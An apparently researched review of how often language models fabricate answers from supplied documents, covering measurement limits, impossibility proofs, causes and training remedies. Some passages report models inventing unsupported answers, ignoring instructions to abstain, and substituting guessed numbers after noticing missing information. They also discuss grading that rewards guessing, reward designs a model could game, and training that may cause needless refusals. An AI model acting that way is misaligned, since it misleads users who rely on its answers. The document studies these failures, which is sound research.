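RAGTruth's labels also miss some fabrications. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares them with a refined version that marks fabrications in 676 replies where the original marked none. Unsupported generalisations are the largest group of newly marked errors, and a quarter are numerical or logical inconsistencies. Some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms on RAGTruth may therefore be real fabrications that the original annotators missed.

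### Why zero failures doesn't mean a zero rate

Even with perfect labels and scoring, a model that makes no errors in a test may still make them later. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, this limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Claiming a rate under 0.1% with 95% confidence therefore requires about 3,000 trials without a failure.

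A small test sets only a very loose upper limit on the true fabrication rate. In 2025, GLM 4.5 fabricated no answers on about 11 trap questions, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 24%.

Repeated runs of the same questions provide less information than new questions, as with GLM 4.5's 1.19%. With *k* runs per question and a correlation of *r* between runs, *N* replies are equivalent to about *N* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The table shows the effect for 375 questions with eight runs each, or 3,000 replies.

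| Correlation between runs | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 667 | 0.45% |
| 1 | 375 | 0.8% |

If the detector misses some fabrications, even more replies are needed. With a sensitivity of 0.80, it would take 3,750 independent replies without a flag to support the same claim of a fabrication rate below 0.1%. In practice, the detector will also raise false alarms on a good model's replies, so people would have to check each flagged reply.

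### Which measured floors hold up?

RIKER's low rates are the most reliable, because its trap questions are built to have no answer and it scores replies without a judge model. Their main weakness is the small sample. Qwen3.5-397B's false-answer rate was 0.3% at 200,000 tokens. If that test used 126 trap questions with eight runs each, as the March study appears to have done, that is three false answers. The upper limit on the true rate would be about 0.9% if the three were independent, or 4.3% if they all came from one question that the model always got wrong. The similar rates at the other two lengths make the higher limit less likely.

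GPT-5.2 answered 54% to 89% of the questions about missing charts. Label error can't explain these high rates either, because OpenAI had removed the charts.

Doctors checked GPT-4's clinical notes sentence by sentence and found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences. Checking each sentence should reduce the averaging problem, but the true rate would be higher if the doctors missed subtle errors.

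The SQuAD 2.0 rates of 8.50% and 11.26% can't be treated as floors, though it is unclear how much lower they should be. The same is true of the 11.7% rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on radiology reports. If 7% of the radiology labels were also wrong and the model had answered all the affected questions correctly, its rate would fall to about 5%. Physicians wrote the radiology questions in a different way from SQuAD's, so the labels could be more or less accurate.

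The best model's 25.8% failure rate on FACTS Grounding is also undecided without the judges' error rates on those replies.

Vectara's lowest current rate, 3.3%, could consist entirely of false alarms if its detector's specificity is 96.7%, or it could be too low if the detector misses many subtle errors. The gap between that rate and Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% is harder to explain by false alarms alone, because the detector would have to flag clean summaries about ten percentage points more often for Gemini 3 Pro than for the best model. Fiedler's results show that differences of this size are possible. The detector flagged only about 250 of the best model's summaries, so people could check them all by hand, along with a sample of those it passed. Vectara would have to arrange this because the articles are private.

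## Do the proofs of unavoidable hallucination apply to documents?

The best-known proofs that language models must hallucinate do not set a floor on how often models fabricate answers from supplied documents. One concerns facts that a model has to remember, and another concerns tasks constructed so that the model fails. A third, from Kalai and colleagues in 2025, involves misjudging whether a text supports an answer, which also happens with documents, but it does not show that this error must occur at any particular rate.

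### Facts seen once in training

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala consider statements that no rule can predict, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assume ideal training data, in which every such statement is true and no document contains more than one. They also assume that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that the statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. The model must also be calibrated, meaning that statements it generates with a given probability appear in ordinary text about that often on average.

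Under these assumptions, with 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − *C* − 300*R* − 7/√*n*

*M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents, *n*. *C* measures how far the model is from being calibrated, and *R* is the ratio of true statements to possible false ones.

The proof starts from a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will be of new species. In the same way, *M* estimates how often ordinary text will state a fact missing from the training data. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about the same total probability as they have in ordinary text. Since the model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all are false, most of that probability goes to false statements.

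Suppose a million training documents each contain one fact, and 200,000 of those facts appear only once. *M* is then 20%. If there are a million false statements for every true one, the last two terms come to about 0.7 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time. If the model's calibration is off by 5 points, the floor falls to 14.3%, and if it is off by 20, there is no floor. Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate of at most *M*, so these assumptions can't yield a much higher floor.

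When a model answers from a document, the fact is in the input, so it doesn't matter how often the fact appeared in training. RIKER tests this almost directly by asking about invented leases and employees. GLM 4.5 answered 97.7% of the single-document questions correctly, whereas models would get nearly every question wrong if rarity in training were decisive.

Kalai and Vempala recognised this limit. They wrote that there is "no clear statistical argument" for why hallucinations about a given source must occur, because a system that can check its output against the source can filter out the mistakes. This filtering requires a reliable check, and the detectors tested on FaithBench and RAGTruth made many errors. Those errors were measured in particular programs, though, and a better detector could make fewer.

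The proof could matter indirectly when a document doesn't contain the answer. If a model is asked for an employee's birthday and the file omits it, the model may instead produce a plausible date. Further training can teach it to decline, though with some loss of calibration. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Two papers from 2026 derive a similar limit from a model's limited memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that a model with limited storage can do best by confidently accepting some false statements, even if its training data are perfect. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) shows that a model that recognises every true fact needs at least log₂(1/*β*) bits of information per fact to keep its rate of accepting false ones down to *β*. That is about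 6.6 bits per fact for a rate of 1% and 10 bits for 0.1%. The paper notes that retrieval reduces the storage needed, since the model no longer has to store every fact itself.

### A task built to defeat the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved a more general result. They treat a language model as a program that returns some text for every input, and assume that each input *s* has exactly one correct output, *f*(*s*). They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives an output other than *f*(*s*) for at least one input *s*.

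Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models and a list of questions, and then chooses correct answers that contradict the models one at a time:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **no** |
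| Correct answer | no | yes | yes |

Model A is wrong on question 1, B on question 2 and C on question 3, because the correct answer to each question is defined to differ from that model's answer. In symbols, the correct answer to question *s*ᵢ is *f*(*s*ᵢ) = Δ(*h*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ)), where *h*ᵢ is the *i*th model and Δ replaces any answer with a different one. The list of models can include every stage of every model's training, so more training doesn't help. If the correct answer to question *i* is defined to differ from the answers of all the first *i* models, each model fails on infinitely many questions. The list can also consist of a single model, so for every computable model there is a computable task on which it errs.

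The diagonal argument uses a task built from the models' own answers, whereas the task of finding the rent in a lease existed before the model did. Finding the rent is also plainly computable. A program that reversed RIKER's templates should answer every question without error, and the diagonal argument doesn't rule out a language model that does the same.

Xu and colleagues concede that their theorem is "inapplicable" when a model receives outside knowledge about the correct answers, as it does from a database. They concede slightly too much, because a model combined with a fixed database is still a program, and the same argument can produce a task it fails. The database helps because it contains information about the user's actual task.

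They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but their formal definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore examines how many inputs a system that never hallucinates can still be guaranteed to answer. For documents, the equivalent question is how much over-abstention a false-answer rate of zero would require.

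Part of the result may still apply to documents. Whether a document supports a statement can be a question of logic, and Xu and colleagues list logical entailment among the problems that models cannot always solve. In first-order logic, which allows statements about "all" and "some", no program can decide every case. Even in simpler logic, no program can decide every case quickly if, as is widely believed, P ≠ NP. A question about a missing pet deposit does not pose such a problem, though a contract with hundreds of interlocking conditions conceivably could.

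### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

The diagonal argument also doesn't show how often errors occur. Suppose a user asks question number *i* with probability 1/2ⁱ. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but it gives a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this observation into a theorem. They strengthen the diagonal result by showing that a single assignment of correct answers can make every model hallucinate. But they also prove that, for any correct answers and any distribution of questions, enough training data can push the probability of hallucination below any chosen level above zero. This requires that the training questions come from the same distribution as the later ones and that every training answer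 is acceptable.

Their proof uses a program that memorises the training answers and returns an empty reply to anything new. Most questions people ask are below some length, and there are only finitely many questions that short. With enough data, the training set will almost certainly include nearly all the ones people are likely to ask.

This is a good reply to Xu and colleagues, but it offers little reassurance about documents. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 32,000-token inputs has about 150,000 digits, and almost every real file is new. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data can be huge and show that no method can avoid this without further assumptions about language. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) also objects to the assumption that later questions resemble the training data.

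The two theorems together do not determine how low the hallucination rate can go in practice. The diagonal argument cannot explain why a model gives false answers to 12% of a set of radiology questions, and the reply cannot show how to reach 0.1%.

### Generating answers and judging them

Kalai and colleagues based their 2025 proof on the link between producing valid answers and recognising them. For each prompt, some plausible responses are valid and the rest are errors. A model can act as a judge if one treats a response as valid whenever the model would generate it with more than a certain probability. The test of this judge is half valid responses from the training distribution and half errors drawn at random. The result is

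error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*

*V* is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and *E* is the smallest number of possible errors. The judge's threshold is a probability of 1/*E*. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to responses above the threshold with the total the training distribution gives them.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept an error, which means the model generates that error with a probability above the threshold. This adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's misjudgement rate, because random errors make up only half of the test. The judge can also reject valid responses, which means the model gives them a low probability while the training distribution gives them a higher one. A calibrated model has to make up the difference with other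 low-probability responses, and most of these are errors because few can be valid.

For birthdays, *V* is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and *E* is 364. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the model must err at least 19.5% of the time, minus *δ*. The 2025 paper also improves the earlier result on rare facts. At 99% confidence, the 2023 bound subtracts 300*R*, which for birthdays is 300/364, or 82 points, so it gives no floor if only 20% of birthdays appear once. The new bound subtracts 2/364 instead. With the same 20% and a billion training examples, it gives a floor of 18.9%, minus *δ*.

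A prompt can contain a document, so this theorem formally covers document question answering. "Valid" then means that the document supports the response, and misjudging support leads to fabrication. But the resulting floor may be zero, for two reasons. First, the test uses random errors, and a model can easily reject a random company name that appears nowhere in a lease. Near misses are harder, such as the Bald Eagle Protection Act in the SQuAD 2.0 question about a whaling treaty. Second, a trap question may have few plausible wrong answers. If the only plausible replies are "Unknown" and ten dates from the document, *V*/*E* is 1/10, and the floor is zero unless the misjudgement rate is above 5%.

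Assuming calibration is also reasonable only for a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. If *δ* were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, so ordinary training tends to keep *δ* small. Later training can increase it again. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and declines any question those can't answer.

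Another version of the theorem fits RIKER better, because it requires exactly one correct response per question and doesn't depend on calibration. For models of a given design and questions with at least *K* possible responses,

error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/*K*) × lowest misjudgement rate for that design

With ten possible responses and a lowest misjudgement rate of 1%, every model of that design would err at least 1.8% of the time. But an unnecessary "Unknown" counts as an error here, so a model at this floor could make all its errors by abstaining unnecessarily and never fabricate an answer. A better design could also lower or remove the floor.

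Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He" end in the same two words, so the model can't distinguish them and errs at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". A newer model that uses the whole sentence has no such limit. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". Over ten trials it answered "2" or "3", although the evidence was in the question. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably. Errors about supplied text can therefore come from a weakness in one model that another doesn't share.

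*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) similarly argues that even if retrieval finds every relevant passage, a model may misread one, fail to resolve a conflict between them, or fail to infer something that none of them states. The possibility of these errors does not imply a minimum rate of hallucination.

### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues also argue that how researchers grade models encourages fabrication. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used this kind of grading.

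They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target *t*, and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering, shown in the table, is above zero exactly when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*.

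| Target | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% confident should answer when the target is 0.75 and decline when it is 0.9. (The paper gives the cost for a target of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

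The argument applies to document tests that give no credit for abstaining, such as Sánchez's data room. No model declined a question in that test, which is consistent with the argument but doesn't show that the grading was the cause.

Tests with trap questions are different because declining is sometimes the correct answer, but they can still reward risky guesses. SQuAD 2.0 has no extra penalty for a false answer, so a model scores best by giving whichever reply is more likely to be right. If it is 50% sure of an answer and 45% sure that the document contains none, it should answer, even though 45% of such answers would be false. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead tests three commercial retrieval products using the kind of penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose. It includes questions whose answers are missing from the product's document collection, to measure how often the product answers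 from the model's memory.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes that better incentives can solve the problem. It argues that a transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no internal state corresponding to ignorance, and that "I don't know" is just a phrase it has learned to produce in familiar situations. This seems too strong for documents. Claude Opus 5's two error rates on the radiology questions summed to 0.22, far below the 1 that random declining would give, so the model can often detect that an answer is missing, whatever its internal state.

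### Proofs about supplied text

Some newer work deals with evidence in the input directly. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) considers systems in which copies of a model debate over several rounds but receive the evidence only once, at the start. Each round depends only on the output of the previous one. If *E* is the evidence and *O*ₜ is the output of round *t*, then

*I*(*E*; *O*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*E*; *O*ₜ)

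where *I* measures how much the output reveals about the evidence. Later rounds can lose information about the evidence but cannot recover it.

This limit doesn't apply to a model that can still read the document while it reasons, but it does apply to some systems that process a document in stages. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 wrote clinical notes from its own list of extracted facts, so anything missing from the list was unavailable at the second stage. The inequality doesn't determine how much information a system will lose, and a system that lost some could still avoid fabrication by leaving those details out.

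*Innovation* (2026) extends the 2023 framework to retrieval by treating the retrieved text as part of what the model has observed. A system that assigns probability to statements beyond that text may continue to hallucinate. This may explain why retrieval doesn't eliminate errors, but it doesn't prove that every system must behave this way.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) includes a positive result despite its title. A program can decide whether the evidence supports a whole reply if the reply contains a finite number of claims and a program can decide whether the evidence supports each one. The second condition can fail if "supports" includes every logical consequence of a long document, because of the limits on deciding logical entailment. It holds if "supports" covers only what the document states or what follows in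 a few simple steps, provided those steps can be defined precisely.

One theorem does apply to any document system, but it sets a floor on abstention. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) considers a system that would be wrong at a rate *μ* if it answered everything. To bring the error rate among the answers it gives down to *α*, it must decline at least

(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

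of the questions. Going from 25% to 5% means declining at least 21%. A system reaches this minimum only if it declines wrong answers and no right ones. In a simulation of a well-calibrated model, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that the same reduction meant discarding 52% of the right answers. The model's confidence was accurate on average but didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

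On the radiology test, 25 of Claude Opus 5's 459 answers were false. To bring that share below 1%, the model would have to withhold at least 21 more answers, and 21 would be enough only if all of them were false.

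## Why do models invent answers, and can training stop it?

Training can greatly reduce false answers, at least to questions like the ones in the training data. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, answered 28.9% of the unanswerable questions in a SQuAD 2.0 test before extra training on that dataset and 5.4% afterwards. Such gains are much less certain to carry over to other documents, partly because false answers have several causes and one dataset may not address them all.

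Researchers tested some of these causes by changing one thing inside a model or in its input and found that its replies changed. For others, they found only that false answers are more common under certain conditions.

### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Training a model only to predict text does not encourage it to decline questions. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, and the model continued with "Pickleball". The name was unfamiliar to the model, but such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. When they asked the same thing as a chat question, the model responded with an apology that it could find no record of such a sports figure.

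The researchers explain the difference in their work published in Transformer Circuits Thread. They broke the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that each respond to a recognisable idea, and traced how these affect one another. One group of features pushes the model to say that it can't answer. Features that are active in any chat switch this group on, so the model refuses by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen the refusal. When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the refusal, and it replies "Basketball".

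To test this account, the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

An ordinary fabrication followed the same pattern. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised the name but could not recall a paper. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models* (Ferrando, 2024) had already found features for known and unknown names with a related method, and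 used them to make a model refuse questions about known people and things.

These interventions therefore provide causal evidence that recognising a name affects whether a model answers, but the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity.

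None of these prompts included a document. When there is one, the model has to detect whether the text contains the answer, which is different from recognising a name. The same mechanism could still cause false answers if the model treats a name as familiar because it appears throughout the file. A trap question about an unrecorded pet deposit for a tenant in the file would then produce more false answers than one about a tenant who isn't in the file. RIKER includes both kinds of question and could test this prediction, but Roig published only a combined rate.

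### Passages that contain part of the answer

A passage can be about the right subject without answering the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a passage sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

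People labelled 115 difficult question-passage pairs by this definition and judged 52 of the passages insufficient. Many of these still mentioned the person or thing in the question. The table shows five models' responses as percentages.

| Model | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: right answer | Insufficient: wrong answer | Sufficient: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
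| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.8 | 9.6 | 34.6 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8 | 9.6 | 36.5 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0 | 9.6 | 40.4 | 1.6 |

Joren and colleagues count only wrong answers as hallucinations, which makes GPT-4o look best. If an answer must come from the document, the right answers count as fabrications too. The fabrication rate then ranges from 27% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with GPT-4o at 38%. These rates are weak evidence about current models because the sample is small and the models tested date from 2024.

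Some of the right answers in their larger datasets were lucky guesses, and others came from what the model had learned in training. For example, one question asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The passage lists the film's actresses but not their television roles. A model that learned about the series in training can still answer correctly, and a reader who checks the passage will see the actress's name and may not notice that the role is missing.

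The table shows only a correlation, because the questions with insufficient passages may differ from the others in other ways. Joren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they added documents to one set of questions. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell from 84.1% to 52%. They suggest that any supplied text makes a model more confident and so more likely to hallucinate.

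The figures don't show this. They appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, and the supplied pages were enough to answer 77.4% of them. A model that declined only the rest would decline about 23%, which is close to Gemini's figure and less than half of Claude's. A fairer test would take only the questions the pages don't answer and compare how often a model declines them with and without the pages.

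Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, ran a cleaner test by deleting one piece of evidence and changing nothing else. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, which give sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations and ask for translations of new ones. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions depend on it. The researchers made two altered versions of each puzzle, deleting a random example from one and the example that the most questions depended on from the other.

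GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were told to rely only on the examples and to reply "N/A" when these were not enough. Deleting an example led Claude to abstain on 21 of the 106 altered puzzles, Gemini on two and GPT-5.4 on none. Ten of Claude's abstentions followed random deletions and 11 followed targeted ones, so they seem to have had little to do with how much the missing example mattered.

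The models may have done slightly better than these numbers indicate. The scores are for whole puzzles, so they may not reflect cases where a model declined only the damaged questions. The method also treats each word as indivisible, although a good solver can sometimes reconstruct a missing word from related ones. Even so, GPT-5.4's zero is striking because it was explicitly asked to abstain.

### Memory that overrides the document

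The linguistics puzzles also suggest that models sometimes answer from memory when the evidence is missing. Gemini 3 Flash judged many of the puzzles unsolvable after information was deleted from them. But on 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90% after the deletion.

The puzzles are public, so the model may have seen the answers in training. But 14 of the 21 cases are ties, and a tie could mean that the model got the damaged questions wrong both times. The other seven are improvements and could be due to chance, because each model tried each version only once. Majmudar and Filatova don't claim to know the cause.

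A post on the forum LessWrong, *entity recognition as a selective modulator of in context*, describes a more direct conflict between memory and text. It reports that the name Mary Mallon, the cook known as "Typhoid Mary", led Llama 3.1 to rank isolation or quarantine first among public health measures, whatever the supplied lab results showed. The exploration was informal and covered one notorious name, and the post acknowledges that its hypotheses need more experiments. It plausibly illustrates memory overriding a document, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

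If models often add facts learned in training to their answers, tests built from invented facts will underestimate the problem. A model has learned nothing about RIKER's fictional tenants, but it may have learned a lot about a famous company whose contract a lawyer uploads.

### Extra text around the same evidence

Most models gave more false answers on RIKER as the collections grew, but this doesn't isolate the effect of length. Longer collections also contain more leases and people, so they have more details a model could mistake for the missing one.

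Other experiments kept the evidence the same and added text around it. In Sánchez's data room, all six models gave more wrong answers with the full folder than with only the relevant files. Joren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems. Shi and colleagues reported the result in the title of their 2023 paper, "Large language models can be easily distracted by irrelevant context".

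Both are interventions, so they show that extra text causes errors. But the questions had answers, and the errors included failed searches and bad reasoning as well as any fabrication. To show that length itself causes false answers, an experiment would need to keep a trap question and a misleading passage fixed and add only unrelated text.

Longer inputs are not always worth that risk. When Joren and colleagues raised the limit on supplied text from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens, the share of questions with sufficient evidence hardly changed.

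### Fine-tuning on unanswerable questions

The most direct remedy is to train a model on examples of the behaviour it should show. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model using many questions and their passages, so that the desired reply to each question becomes more likely. If a question is unanswerable, the desired reply is an abstention.

Sekharan and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models on 87,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, using a pair of empty brackets to mark an abstention. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then tested the models on 10,000 other questions from the same dataset, 5,010 of them labelled unanswerable.

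| Model | False-answer rate before (%) | False-answer rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1 | 11.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9 | 5.4 |

Fine-tuning mattered more than size here. The tuned 20-billion-parameter model gave far fewer false answers than the untuned 70-billion-parameter one. Size still helped after tuning, but almost entirely by improving abstention. The two tuned Llama models matched the reference answer on nearly the same number of answerable questions (4,681 and 4,684), while the larger one correctly abstained on 327 more unanswerable questions.

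Fine-tuning can also backfire. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small model, on 2,000 questions from HotPotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions that often require combining two facts. In one version, they replaced 400 of the answers with "I don't know", choosing only questions whose passages were insufficient to answer them. After training, the model declined to answer 2.0% of test questions, down from 9.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%.

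The training data probably explain this failure. Only about 44% of the questions in that part of HotPotQA had sufficient passages, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 did not. The answers to 400 of these were changed to "I don't know", but the other 720 or so trained the model to give answers their passages did not support. Joren and colleagues also kept whichever version of the model gave the most correct answers, which favours models that attempt more questions. The SQuAD training data were much larger and paired every question labelled unanswerable with an abstention.

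In preference training, the developer supplies pairs of replies instead of one desired reply, and trains the model to favour the better of each pair. The developer could prefer whichever reply the document supports, which suits summaries and long answers, where no single reply is correct. But the method depends on someone judging support reliably, and both people and judge models miss subtle unsupported claims. If they prefer a fluent summary with one invented detail, the training will make such details more likely.

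### Do the gains carry over to other documents?

Sekharan and colleagues tested their tuned models only on SQuAD 2.0, where each passage is a single Wikipedia paragraph. They capped the training examples at 512 tokens for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the largest. RIKER's shortest collection is about 30 times the higher cap.

Even without tuning, how often a model invents answers on one test does not reliably predict how often it will on another. Llama 3.3 70B answered 28.9% of the unanswerable SQuAD questions but 54% of RIKER's trap questions at 128,000 tokens. A tuned model may also have learned how SQuAD's paid workers tended to write trap questions, which would not help it with a physician's question about a scan.

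GPT-5's results are another reason for doubt. It was trained to say when a chart was missing and usually did so, but it performed much worse on AbstentionBench's wider range of questions.

A convincing test would measure both of the tuned Llama model's error rates on radiology reports and on long collections of leases. Some of the gains might carry over, since the model would still be checking whether a passage answers a question. But there is no good reason to assume that the 5.4% rate on Wikipedia paragraphs would be the same on contracts.

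### Does reasoning training weaken abstention?

Developers train reasoning models mostly on problems that have solutions. In "AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions" (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues found that this training did not help models recognise problems without solutions.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of six open-weight models. Half of the test came from AbstentionBench, and the other half included school mathematics problems with a necessary number removed. The prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to abstain if so.

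Every reasoning model did worse at abstaining than at answering. The ordinary versions did better at abstaining overall, although two of the six pairs did not show this pattern clearly. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training caused the difference. That is likely, but the two versions of a model can differ in other parts of their training. The gap between answering and abstaining would also widen if reasoning training only made a model better at answering.

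On unanswerable problems, the models mentioned the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept going. Some substituted an estimate, such as a typical number of students on a campus, and calculated an answer from it. People were better than all the reasoning models at recognising when to abstain, and spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

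This failure differs from the one in Anthropic's experiments, where Claude 3.5 Haiku named the wrong paper because a familiar name suppressed its default refusal. These models detected the gap but answered anyway, so better detection alone would not have prevented the failure.

Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. In Lewis's RIKER results, reasoning mode nearly eliminated one model's false answers but doubled another's. Each comparison used the same model with reasoning on and off, so it is a better test of reasoning itself, though not of the training that produced it.

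### A reward for stopping when information is missing

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to reverse the problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's own replies and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Their reward has one part for the final reply and another for the reasoning:

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5 × *a* − 0.5 × *e*, where *e* = (*n* − *k*)/*n*

The first part, *a*, is 1 if the model responds correctly and 0 otherwise. For an unanswerable question, the correct response is to abstain. The second part, *e*, is the share of the reasoning that comes after the first sentence that mentions missing information. The position of that sentence is *k*, and *n* is the total number of sentences in the reasoning. A judge model reads the sentences one at a time to find *k*.

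Suppose a problem asks how many pencils a class needs but omits the number of pupils. The program samples several replies to it, and in four of them the model flags the missing number in the fifth sentence.

| What the model does after noticing the gap | *n* | *e* | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes one more sentence and declines | 6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | +1.40 |
| Keeps trying for 15 sentences, then declines | 20 | 0.75 | 0.63 | +0.47 |
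| Assumes 30 pupils and soon answers | 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.73 |
| Assumes 30 pupils after a long attempt | 20 | 0.75 | 0.13 | −1.13 |

The advantage is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with limits on how far each step can move the model. A correct reply always earns more than 0.5 and an incorrect one never does, so a quick false reply can't earn more than a correct one.

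It could gain by mentioning missing information later, because a higher *k* also reduces *e*. The researchers checked for this and found that the models mostly shortened their reasoning instead, while *k* stayed about the same or fell.

Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the share of unanswerable questions on which the models correctly abstained rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A simpler reward that counted only correct responses also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by 2 points, but it shortened the reasoning much less. A reward that penalised all long reasoning lowered accuracy by 9 points. The simpler reward may therefore be almost as good for someone who cares about false answers but not about computing costs.

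All three rewards give a correct abstention as much credit as a correct answer, which changes the incentive that Kalai and colleagues blame for guessing. But they penalize a false answer no more than an unnecessary refusal. A hospital more worried about false answers could penalize them more heavily, though the model would probably then refuse more often.

The training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so this study doesn't show that the gains carry over to new kinds of document either. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, a far higher share than most offices would see, and training on that mix could teach a model to decline too readily. Tsvilodub and colleagues don't report how often the models declined questions that could be answered. They describe their accuracy figure as the accuracy of the answers a model provided, so it may not reflect extra refusals.

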